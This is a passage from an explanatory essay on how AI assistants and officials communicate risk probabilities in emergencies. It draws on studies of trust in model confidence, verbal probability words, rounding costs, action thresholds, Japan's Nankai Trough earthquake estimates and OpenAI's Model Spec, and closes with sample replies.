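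For somebody planning a military raid, both reactions would usually be sensible, but in a medical emergency they could conflict. Avoiding risk would lead the man to call an ambulance, while gathering more information could mean sending the assistant six more questions as his heart muscle is dying. The experiments can't show which reaction would be stronger, because professionals deciding whether to approve an operation are in a very different position from a person deciding whether his own pain is serious.

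The same experiments also partly support critics of exact probabilities. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were worst at the task. Numbers thus seem safer for people who receive them than for people who produce them. Experiments on people can't show whether a language model becomes more overconfident when it must write a percentage.

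### Judging an AI assistant's replies

Most replies contain no percentage, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely the assistant is to be right, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, asked them to estimate the chance that each was correct, and compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

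When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. People were also less well calibrated than the models, and they mostly overestimated how reliable the answers were on the multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

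In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. People adjusted their confidence to match the wording. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This could be a problem in emergencies, because the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested wrote 69% more when the patient sounded anxious. A frightened person may get a longer reply and trust it more, even though it is no more reliable.

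Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probability, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. They did not answer the questions more accurately themselves, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. Similarly, if the assistant says it is unsure, the man may know to distrust its answer, but he still won't know whether he is having a heart attack.

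A more recent experiment examined admissions of doubt that appear in the wrong place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Participants decided whether to accept or question each move, and only about 36% of the moves were correct. One of the five groups could see the board, and the table covers the four that couldn't.

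| What participants read | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

When people saw only the original messages, they accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Describing the chosen piece helped a lot, because people could check it against the instruction. Adding a statement of doubt to about half of the wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could do that only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

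In the last row, which is the realistic case, the model rated how likely each piece was to be the right one, and the researchers added the statement of doubt when those ratings were widely spread. Of the moves they marked this way, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the doubt was little better than random. People still took it seriously, and when it appeared on a correct move, they accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who had read only the description. GPT-5.5's confidence in its predictions about brain patients would be just as poor a basis for deciding when to express doubt, because it was almost the same whether the predictions were right or wrong.

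The description of the piece suggests a more dependable approach, in which an assistant tells the man which facts its estimate depends on, such as his age and how long the tightness has lasted. He could then correct any facts it had wrong, but this would not help him find errors in its medical judgment.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested percentages directly, although the percentages expressed confidence in the answer, not the risk of an event. They showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the replies were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times too high. Some people also saw a confidence rating under the reply, either a label ("high" or "low") or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw sources or no indicator.

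People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave its confidence as a percentage than when it used a label, by 0.13 standard deviations. The level of confidence made little difference. Across all formats, people rated high-confidence replies 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence replies 3.62, so on average they still considered low-confidence replies more accurate than not. The format no longer had a detectable effect on trust once people learned whether the reply was right, but a user in an emergency might not find that out until it was too late to help.

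The confidence figures may have had so little effect partly because people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users before the experiment. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the reply was correct, others the proportion of the reply that was correct, and others how closely the reply followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during their interviews.

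### Time pressure and fear

None of the participants in these experiments was deciding what to do about their own emergency. Witteman and colleagues' participants imagined using a website, and Poelitz and colleagues' participants took about 24 minutes to judge somebody else's puzzle. Warren and colleagues required participants to look at the conversation for at least 30 seconds, which is a long time for someone who thinks he is having a heart attack. Kerr and colleagues' participants came closest because they were living through the first months of a pandemic, but they were answering a paid survey about people in their seventies.

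Any conclusion about frightened people has to be inferred from studies of calm ones. Some of the findings probably carry over. Short figures should still be easier to remember than long ones such as "2.133%". It is much less certain that a range would still reduce trust so little. A frightened reader might notice only the higher number, or take any range as a sign that the assistant doesn't know, and stop reading before the advice. Developers who want to use ranges in emergencies should treat their effect there as unknown.

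### Japan's two probabilities for one earthquake

In September 2025, the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee revised one of Japan's best-known risk figures, the chance of a Nankai Trough megaquake within 30 years. It replaced "about 80%" with "about 60–90% or higher" and listed a second estimate of 20–50% beside it. This was the first time two probabilities had appeared for a single earthquake, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025).

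The Nankai Trough runs along the seabed off Japan's Pacific coast. It has produced at least nine earthquakes of roughly magnitude 8 to 9 since 684, generally 100 to 150 years apart, and the last was in 1946. In the government's worst case, the next one would kill 298,000 people.

The old figure came from a "time-predictable" model, which assumes that a larger slip in one earthquake means a longer wait for the next. The committee estimated the size of past slips from measurements of how far the ground had risen at a single port, Murotsu, in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. This gave a probability of 60–70% in 2013, which rose as the years passed without an earthquake and reached about 80% in January 2025.

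Critics objected that the calculation ignored errors in the measurements from Murotsu, and that the committee used this model for no other earthquake, which might have inflated the result. In response, the committee combined the old model with the BPT model, which it uses for other earthquakes, and allowed for errors in the data. This produced "60–90% or higher". The committee then ran the BPT model alone, without the Murotsu measurements, and got 20–50%. The danger had not changed, because there was no new sign of movement in the Earth's crust.

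"About 80%" was falsely precise even though it was a round number. It hid the uncertainty in three old measurements and the choice of model, and the choice of model mattered more.

JST warns against merging the two ranges into "20–90% or higher". Each range describes the uncertainty that remains if its model is right, and the merged range would look like the result of one very uncertain calculation. It would include 55%, which neither model supports, and hide that the answer depends mainly on whether the Murotsu measurements are a good guide. To get a single estimate, the committee would have had to decide how much weight to give each model, but it said it couldn't determine which was scientifically better. The same problem arises when two medical models give a patient risks of 3% and 37%. Reporting the risk as "3% to 37%" would hide the disagreement, which is what a doctor would most need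 to look into.

The committee recommended emphasizing the higher range, on the principle of "act when in doubt". Both ranges put the earthquake in the highest of Japan's three danger ranks, which starts at 26%, although the lower range begins below that. Either estimate therefore justifies the same preparations, such as tsunami shelters, stronger buildings and evacuation drills. JST reports that the change still caused confusion in the areas the government has designated for earthquake preparation, but gives no details. The committee's chair, Naoshi Hirata, responded that the earthquake could happen at any time and that preparations should continue.

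"Act when in doubt" is a rule for deciding what to do, not evidence that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. It works here because preparing is worthwhile at either 20% or 90%. An insurer setting prices would need to take the lower range just as seriously. Local officials also had reason to be confused, since the two ranges they received don't overlap. The experiments on trust tested only one range at a time, so they can't show whether people would cope any better with two.

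## Words or numbers

An assistant could avoid false precision by leaving out the figure and telling the man that his tight chest is "unlikely" to be a heart attack. Many doctors talk this way. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which family physicians used numbers or graphics to describe cardiovascular risk in only 27% of visits and relied on words in the rest. But the man then has to guess what "unlikely" means, and people's guesses differ widely.

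### How people read risk words

Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, published between 1967 and 2020, of how people without medical training respond to words for health risks. In 24 of the studies, participants said what probability they thought a word stood for.

| Word | Average reading | Averages in different studies | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
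| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The individual answers come from only four studies, and a single odd answer can set either end of a range, so most people probably disagree less than the last column suggests. Still, some people take "rare" to mean a higher probability than others take "common" to mean. Two studies compared people's readings with the European Commission's official definitions, and on average 70% of participants got the definitions wrong. One of these studies had only 50 participants, but they were patients in the chest-pain unit of an emergency department, reading about the risks of treatment for a heart attack.

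Misreadings like these can have serious consequences. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

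People may also read a probability word differently depending on how severe the event is, though the evidence conflicts. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, say that people tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe. In their example, someone who takes a "slight chance" of rain showers to mean 1–5% might take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Andreadis and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with "rare" averaging 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones. Each of those averages comes from only three studies, and Ripberger and colleagues rate the research on this question as weak, so it is unclear whether the man would read "unlikely" as a higher or a lower risk because the event is a heart attack.

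### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

On average, people take "unlikely" to mean 18%, almost exactly the assistant's 17.3%. The word could still mislead the man, because risk words also affect which possibility he focuses on. "A small chance of a heart attack" draws attention to the possibility that he is having one, while "unlikely to be a heart attack" draws attention to the possibility that he isn't. Psychologists call this directionality, and describe the first phrase as positive and the second as negative, whether or not the event is good.

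Describing a risk with a positive or a negative phrase can change what people do. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022), people chose to take precautions against a climate-related danger more often when positive phrases described the risk, which also meant more false alarms. People were also more likely to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working, even though they took that phrase to mean a lower probability than the negative one.

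A risk word can therefore act as implicit advice. "Unlikely" could encourage the man to wait and see, and "a small chance" could encourage him to call an ambulance, although either phrase fairly describes a 17% risk. If the assistant thinks he should call, it should tell him so directly, without undercutting that advice by opening with "This is unlikely to be a heart attack".

Numbers aren't entirely neutral either. Dhami and Mandel report that people perceive them as positive, so "17%" also draws attention to the heart attack, though people were more cautious after a positive phrase than after the equivalent number. Numbers have an advantage when the less likely outcome happens. In the experiments Dhami and Mandel review, forecasters then lost more credibility if they had called the event "unlikely" than if they had given it a 20% chance.

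### Using both

A natural compromise is to give both the word and the number. Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies to advise weather forecasters, and recommend putting a number beside every risk word. "Severe thunderstorms are possible this evening" would become "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening". When understanding the probability is especially important, they recommend giving the number first or leaving out the word. A forecaster without a number should at least say whether the chance is low, medium or high, because people interpret phrases such as "it is possible" in too many ways.

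They also recommend naming the reference class. One of their examples explains a 2% chance of tornadoes by adding that there will be one within 25 miles "on 1 in 50 days like today". The assistant could similarly tell the man that its figure comes from people who went to hospital by ambulance with chest pain, so he could see that it might not fit his own case.

The evidence behind this advice is uneven. Ripberger and colleagues rated the studies of risk words low in quality, while the studies of numbers were better at establishing cause and effect but rarely used representative samples. They are more confident that probabilities are useful in general. The published version of their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that ordinary people can understand probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that presenting them this way generally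 improves decisions.

Dhami and Mandel are less enthusiastic about combining words with numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns a range of probabilities to each of its risk words. When researchers printed these ranges beside the words, the share of interpretations that matched the official meaning rose from 28% to only 54%. In a study of cancer treatments, people who saw a word and a number gave higher estimates of the side effects than people who saw only the number. Dhami and Mandel conclude that exact numbers are better than words for important decisions. Both reviews, however, recommend putting the number before any word.

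Most patients seem to want numbers too. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues could compare, between 54% and 95% of people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Dhami and Mandel report that people who are bad with numbers also have more trouble with risk words, and the reviews offer little evidence that words work better for them.

Ranges can lead people to delay a decision, a drawback that the experiments on trust could not reveal. In one study that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of the people who saw a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was costly. Other people treated the top or bottom of a range as the most likely value. A man who reads "roughly 10% to 25%" might put off calling until he knows more, which is a good reason to put the advice before the figure.

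### How models use risk words

If an assistant does use a word, the man may read it as a different probability from the one the model attaches to it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes an August 2026 comparison of 19 models with older studies of people. The researchers gave each model 11 words or phrases, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The models put the words in the same order as people did and gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were generally higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

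The researchers infer that people will underestimate the probability a model assigns to "unlikely", so a patient who reads that a complication is "unlikely" would be falsely reassured. However, they didn't test any readers, and the effect looks small. People's figures for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' figures were only about five points higher per word, much less than the differences among people. The gap was about two points wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the researchers call this "suggestive rather than established".

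They also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was off from the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that gives only k different numbers must be off by at least 25/k points on average. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its minimum was 1.7 points. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was off by 26.8 points, slightly worse than if it had always answered 50. Even with a good model, then, putting a risk into words introduces an error of several points, before any error in how a person interprets them.

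The July 2026 test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues is closer to what an assistant does, because the models had to put simulated predictions into words. Each prediction was a set of 100 probabilities, such as 8%, 6% and 12%. Seven phrases described the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and seven described the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models on both, scoring 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37 for uncertainty.

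To score likelihood, the researchers compared pairs of predictions that had received different phrases and calculated how often the stronger phrase went with the higher probability. They reduced the score if the model had left some of the seven phrases unused, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases, almost always kept them in order, and consistently gave each probability level the same phrase. Its choices differed from experts' definitions by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models.

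For uncertainty, the researchers checked whether the more certain phrases were used for predictions with more evidence behind them, expressed as an imaginary number of past cases between 50 and 950. GPT-5.4 mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the evidence, so it lost points for poor ordering and for unused phrases. The penalty for unused phrases is large, since a model that used only three of the seven could score at most 0.56 even if it put every prediction in the right order. A model that picked among all seven at random would score about 0.50, higher than GPT-5.4's 0.37.

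GPT-5.4's score rises to 0.57, still far below 0.96, if uncertainty means the spread of the 100 probabilities, measured by their variance. Spread and the number of past cases can disagree as measures of uncertainty, because probabilities near 0% or 100% have less room to vary. A prediction of 5% based on 50 cases has a typical spread of about 3.5 points, while a prediction of 45% based on 150 cases has a spread of about 4 points. A model that called the 5% prediction more certain would be wrong by number of cases but right by spread. Spread seems the fairer measure, since the models saw it and not the number of cases.

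This test also casts some doubt on the idea that models' words make risks sound too small. All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong for the numbers, although GPT-5.4's average error in that direction was only one point. The test compared the models' phrases with experts' definitions, not with ordinary readers' interpretations, so it doesn't settle the question. With a current model, the man's reading of the word probably causes more error than the model's choice of it.

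Confidence words are also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 describe their confidence in words, then converted the words to numbers based on how people interpret them on average. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on grade-school math problems. A word that is informative on one kind of question can therefore mislead on another.

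### The cost of rounding

Even if everybody agreed on what each word meant, words would still be coarser than numbers. The Brier score shows how much this matters. If the true probability is p and the assistant reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how a single case will turn out. The second term, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. If the man's true risk is 17.3%, reporting 17% adds 0.000009 to the expected score and reporting 20% adds 0.0007.

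Replacing numbers with a few categories works like rounding. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over a category of width w and the assistant always reports the midpoint, the mean squared error is w²/12. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points therefore produces a mean squared error of about 0.0008, while being ten points off produces a squared error of 0.01, 12 times as much. For most assistants, poor estimates are therefore a much bigger problem than rounded ones.

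Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts about world politics are rounded into seven, three or two equal categories. Seven categories correspond to a typical official list of risk words, three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge", which show only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. The last three columns show the average increase in the Brier score from rounding.

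| Categories | Cost by the formula | Untrained, working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.0017 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 0.0093 | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | 0.021 | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |

The results for untrained forecasters are close to what the formula predicts. Their average score was 0.189, so an extra 0.0093 would raise it by about 5%. For superforecasters, tiny original errors again inflate the average percentage increase. Rounding to seven categories made their scores 40% worse on average, but 10% worse on the median question.

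Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers rather than testing actual words, which assumes that readers know the midpoint of each category. Real readers don't, so words lose more accuracy than the table suggests. If the man's risk is 17% and he reads "unlikely" as 40%, the loss of accuracy is 0.053, about 30 times the average loss from rounding to seven categories. This is a strong argument for writing "about 17%" instead of "unlikely", but almost no argument for the decimal in "17.3%".

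The Brier score is a poor guide for very small risks, since rounding 0.1% to zero costs only 0.000001.

### Stating how firm an estimate is

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues against rounding as a way to express doubt. "Roughly 10%" doesn't show how rough the estimate is, and it loses information if the best guess was 12%. Lewis would keep the 12% and add how far more work might move it, which he calls the estimate's resilience. In one of his examples, the chance of famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, and another five hours of work would probably move that estimate by six points.

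One objection is that ordinary forecasters can't tell 10% from 12%, so rounding loses nothing. Lewis replies that researchers may have too little data to detect the loss. A forecaster's fine distinctions can be unreliable but still right slightly more often than not, and rounding would remove that small advantage.

Another objection is that the loss may be real but too small to matter. Lewis answers that an estimate is worth improving if the decision changes between 10% and 12%, and that if there is no time to do so, the unrounded figure is still the better one to act on. He accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words, and says someone going into town should say "back in quarter of an hour-ish", not 13 minutes with a margin of error.

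Lewis is mainly concerned with analysts who use estimates in further calculations, where rounding errors can build up. The man with the tight chest won't calculate anything further from his 17%. A developer could have the assistant keep the unrounded figure for its own calculations and round it only in the reply.

The idea of resilience is more useful to him. "About 17%, but a heart tracing and a blood test could change that a lot" would show him that the figure is provisional and why he needs to be examined. But GPT-5.4's low score for uncertainty and GPT-5.5's uninformative confidence about brain patients both suggest that models are worst at handling this uncertainty. An assistant can safely name the tests that would change its estimate, since that is ordinary medical knowledge, but it would need evidence from past cases to claim that the estimate is accurate to within five points.

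### Skilled forecasters and first guesses

The case for exact numbers is strongest for people who are very good at forecasting. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in a tournament that lasted several years. They could research each question and revise their answers, and they made the average forecast 76 days before the question closed. In an emergency, an assistant usually answers within seconds, based on a few typed lines.

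The ability to make useful fine distinctions doesn't seem to depend on being good at math. Friedman and colleagues found that it was related to forecasting skill, practice, an hour of training and working in a team, but not to education or numeracy scores once they accounted for skill. They estimated that an otherwise average forecaster with no training or team could reliably use about three categories, or perhaps more if small losses went undetected.

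An assistant's first guess is more like that untrained forecaster's than a superforecaster's, although the comparison is loose. A model is trained on far more medical text than any volunteer has read. The man's question is also about something that is already happening, and Friedman and colleagues expect such questions to allow finer distinctions than forecasts do. But that advantage depends on good information about the present, and the assistant hasn't seen a heart tracing.

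In the best direct evidence, sorting GPT-5.5's predictions about brain patients into four ranges lost some information, but that model had scans and blood tests. Nobody has published a similar test of estimates based only on what a frightened person types. Until somebody does, a figure rounded to the nearest five or ten percentage points is a reasonable choice for risks like the man's. It is coarse enough not to suggest knowledge the assistant lacks, and much clearer than "unlikely".

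## Deciding whether to give a number in an emergency

An assistant that rounds the man's risk to 15% or 20% still has to decide whether to give him the number. That depends mostly on what he could do differently if he knew it. He is choosing between calling an ambulance and waiting, so he only needs to know whether his risk is above a certain level.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked it out for medical treatment in 1975, and the same reasoning applies to calling an ambulance or evacuating.

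Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the benefit of acting when it is, and C the cost of acting when it isn't. Someone who acts gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, acting is therefore worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is better whenever this is above zero, which happens when

p > C / (C + B)

For chest pain, C covers an unnecessary ambulance ride, some hours in hospital and perhaps a bill. B is the harm that early treatment prevents, averaged over heart attacks of every severity. Nobody has measured either for this man, but the illustrative values C = 1 and B = 49 give a threshold of 1/50, or 2%.

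| Risk of a heart attack | Average value of calling |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 17.3% | 7.65 |
| 30% | 14 |

The range of 10% to 25% from the rewording test reflects only how much the answers varied. The reference class may also fit him badly, so a more realistic range might be 5% to 30%. Every figure in that range is well above 2%, so the advice is the same. The reply should therefore open with "Call an ambulance now" and give any number afterwards. The decimal in "17.3%" would matter only if his threshold lay between about 17.25% and 17.35%, and nobody knows their threshold that precisely.

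The conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented 49 either. Calling is worthwhile if B is at least five times C at a risk of 17%, or at least 19 times C at a risk of 5%. Waiting would be the better choice only for someone who minds a wasted trip a great deal or expects very little from early treatment.

The probability and the benefit must refer to the same event. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the classic formula counts outcomes twice when the definition of a disease already includes them. An assistant could make a similar mistake if the man asked how likely he was to die. The average benefit of treating heart attacks already accounts for the many people who would survive without treatment. Multiplying it by the probability of death, instead of the probability of a heart attack, would count their survival twice and understate the value of an ambulance.

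### The value of waiting

A range matters more when the threshold for acting falls inside it. Suppose a family beside a rising river asks whether to leave. They lose 1 unit from a needless evacuation and gain 9 from a necessary one, so their threshold for leaving is a 10% risk that the flood reaches the house. Based on the evidence, that risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%.

| Choice | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% | Average |
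|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave now | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Learn the risk, then decide | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If they have to decide immediately, they should leave, because the average risk of 12.5% is above 10% and leaving is worth 0.25 units. If they could first learn which figure was right, they would stay at 5% and leave at 20%, for an average of 0.5 units. The information is worth the difference, 0.25 units, which is a quarter of the loss from a needless evacuation. Waiting for it is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is smaller than 0.25 units.

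The main cost of waiting is the chance that the flood cuts off the road. Let r be the probability that this happens before they leave, if the flood does come. Waiting and leaving now are then equally good when

0.5 × [0.2 × 9 × (1 − r) − 0.8] = 0.25

which gives r ≈ 0.28. Looking up the official river forecast takes a minute and is almost certainly worth it. Waiting three hours for the next forecast might not be. They can also pack while they look, which makes the wait cheaper still.

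When there is no time to learn more, only the average risk matters, so leaving is worth 0.25 units whether the risk is known to be 12.5% or is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. A range matters mainly for deciding whether to seek more information, and only if some of the possible answers would change the decision. If the two possibilities were 15% and 25%, the family should leave in either case and would gain nothing by finding out which was right.

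The man's range is wider than the family's, but for the same reason, he shouldn't answer six more questions before he calls. The ambulance crew will also take a heart tracing, which is the best source of information.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing to their model and replaced its single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing first. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. Calling an ambulance is largely a way of getting a test, so it makes sense at a much lower risk than giving, say, a clot-dissolving drug that can cause serious bleeding.

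Leaving out a range can do great damage when people have time to act on it. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. Months ahead, the National Weather Service issued an outlook that gave just two fixed flood levels. People in the city interpreted these differently and generally didn't realize the river could rise much higher. The crest forecasts remained several feet too low until a few days before the peak, and the city suffered major damage.

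A later analysis found that the crest was within the normal error for such a forecast, but nobody had told the city what that error was. The city engineer said that, with proper notice, they could have protected Grand Forks to almost any height. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the city had months, which was certainly enough time to consider raising the flood defenses.

### Five questions before giving a number

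The arithmetic suggests an order in which a developer, or someone judging a reply, can take the decision.

1. **Is immediate action already clear?** If acting is better at every plausible risk, the reply should begin with the action.
2. **Would a number change what the person does?** It could if the threshold lies inside the range of plausible risks, or if the person is about to ignore the advice.
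3. **Is there an official or validated source?** A current warning, an evacuation order or a tested risk calculator is usually better than the assistant's own estimate, provided it covers this person's situation.
4. **How wide is the honest range?** It should allow for a poorly matched reference class as well as for answers that vary from one wording to the next.
5. **Did the person ask for a number?** If so, the assistant should give what it honestly can, after the advice. If not, it should include a number only when the number could change the decision.

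The official source comes before the range because finding one can make the assistant's own estimate unnecessary. The person's request comes last only because answering it shouldn't delay urgent advice. The request still matters a lot, and the assistant should answer a direct question even when the number wouldn't change anything.

The table applies the questions to the man, the family, and someone standing outside a cracked apartment building after an earthquake.

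| Question | Tight chest | Rising river | Cracked building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is action clear? | Yes, call an ambulance | No | Yes, stay outside |
| Would a number change it? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Official or validated source? | Only rates for similar patients | Flood warnings and evacuation orders | Aftershock forecasts, but for the region |
| Honest range | 5–30% | 5–20% | Unknown |
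| What to write | Advice, then a rough range if he asks | Where to check, and when to leave regardless | Advice, and why there is no figure for the building |

Telling someone it is safe to stay at home requires stronger evidence than telling them to go to hospital. If the threshold for going is a 2% risk of a heart attack, the whole range of plausible risks has to be below 2%, not just the best guess. To rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 150 closely similar past cases with no heart attacks. A few typed lines seldom give enough detail to identify such similar cases. A reassuring "probably about 1%" from an assistant is therefore riskier than an alarming "about 15%", even if both are equally rough.

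### Figures that must be exact

Some numbers in an emergency reply are instructions, and rounding or widening them can do harm. For an adult whose heart has stopped, resuscitation guidelines call for 100 to 120 chest compressions a minute, about 5 to 6 cm deep. These ranges are targets for the rescuer and don't express doubt, so widening the rate to 60 to 160 to sound modest would be bad first aid.

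Drug doses leave even less room for error. A misplaced decimal point turns 0.3 mg into 3 mg, and the right amount can depend on the product and the patient's age and weight. Adding "I'm 90% sure" to a dose doesn't help much, because the person still has to give a specific amount.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has two relevant examples. One concerns a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. A hash with any error is useless, so the model should give the hash if it remembers it reliably and otherwise recommend a tool that can calculate it. In the other, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name on the label, and guessing that it looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation.

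An assistant that isn't sure of a dose should send the person to the label, a pharmacist, a poison line or the emergency dispatcher. A developer can reduce the need for this by giving the assistant official first-aid instructions to copy from instead of relying on memory.

### Sample replies

The man's first message could get a reply like this:

> Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself. Chest tightness that lasts twenty minutes can be a heart attack. Unlock the front door and sit down while you wait. About 1 in 10 people who go to hospital by ambulance with chest pain are having a heart attack. Your own risk could be lower or higher, but it is high enough to call.

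The "1 in 10" is the rate from the Danish ambulance study. If he had not asked, the first paragraph would be enough.

Suppose he writes back that he wants a percentage for himself and won't call until he has one. Refusing would waste time, and so would a lecture on probability:

> My rough guess is 15%, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Even 5% is high enough to call an ambulance. Please call now, and we can go through the figure while you wait.

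This gives him what he asked for, along with a statement that the advice holds across the whole range. Without that statement, he might take 5% as a reason to stay on the sofa.

He may still decide not to go. The assistant should then find out why, because he may know something about the cost of going that it doesn't:

> It's your decision, but I think waiting is dangerous. Is something making it hard to go, such as the cost or someone you look after? The emergency operator may be able to help with that. If you feel faint or short of breath, or the pain spreads, call at once.

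For the family by the river, the official information is more useful than any estimate the assistant could make:

> Check now whether your address is under an evacuation order, and have someone pack while you look. If it is, or if water is nearing your only road out, leave immediately. I can't see live warnings or river levels, so don't take my reply as a sign that you're safe.

The last sentence wouldn't suit an assistant that has live alerts, which would be a much better product. Fadurudeen's test suggests that a developer can't rely on an instruction alone to produce this wording.

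An honest reply to the person outside the cracked building may contain no risk estimate at all:

> Stay outside and away from the walls until an inspector has checked the building. I can't give you a percentage chance of collapse, because that depends on damage I can't see. If there is an official aftershock forecast for your area, it will give the chance of another strong earthquake, but not of your building falling.

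This answer withholds a number, explains why, and directs the person to a figure that does exist. By contrast, the chatbots studied by Jackson and colleagues often gave anxious patients no number even when an official one existed.

### What developers and officials recommend

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model should generally express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. This fits the threshold arithmetic quite well, since uncertainty should affect whether the family looks for a better forecast but not whether the man calls. But OpenAI also calls for more explicit uncertainty when a mistake could cause serious harm, and a model that applied this mechanically could open its reply to the man with three sentences of doubt.

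The same version tells models to express their own uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. That is sensible for a model's confidence in its answers, because models' confidence figures have been poor. It is unclear whether the rule also covers risk estimates, such as the chance of a heart attack. A model that applied it to them would not volunteer a percentage, even to a family whose decision depended on one.

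The model should use round numbers, words such as "about", or a range for quantities it is unsure of. In OpenAI's example, which is about how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, "100–150" is acceptable and "127" is a violation. By that standard, the model could give a risk as "5% to 30%" but not as "17.3%".

OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for hashes but poorly for risks, because a single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 17% was right. A developer who used the ranking to reward confidence would need another way to judge probabilities.

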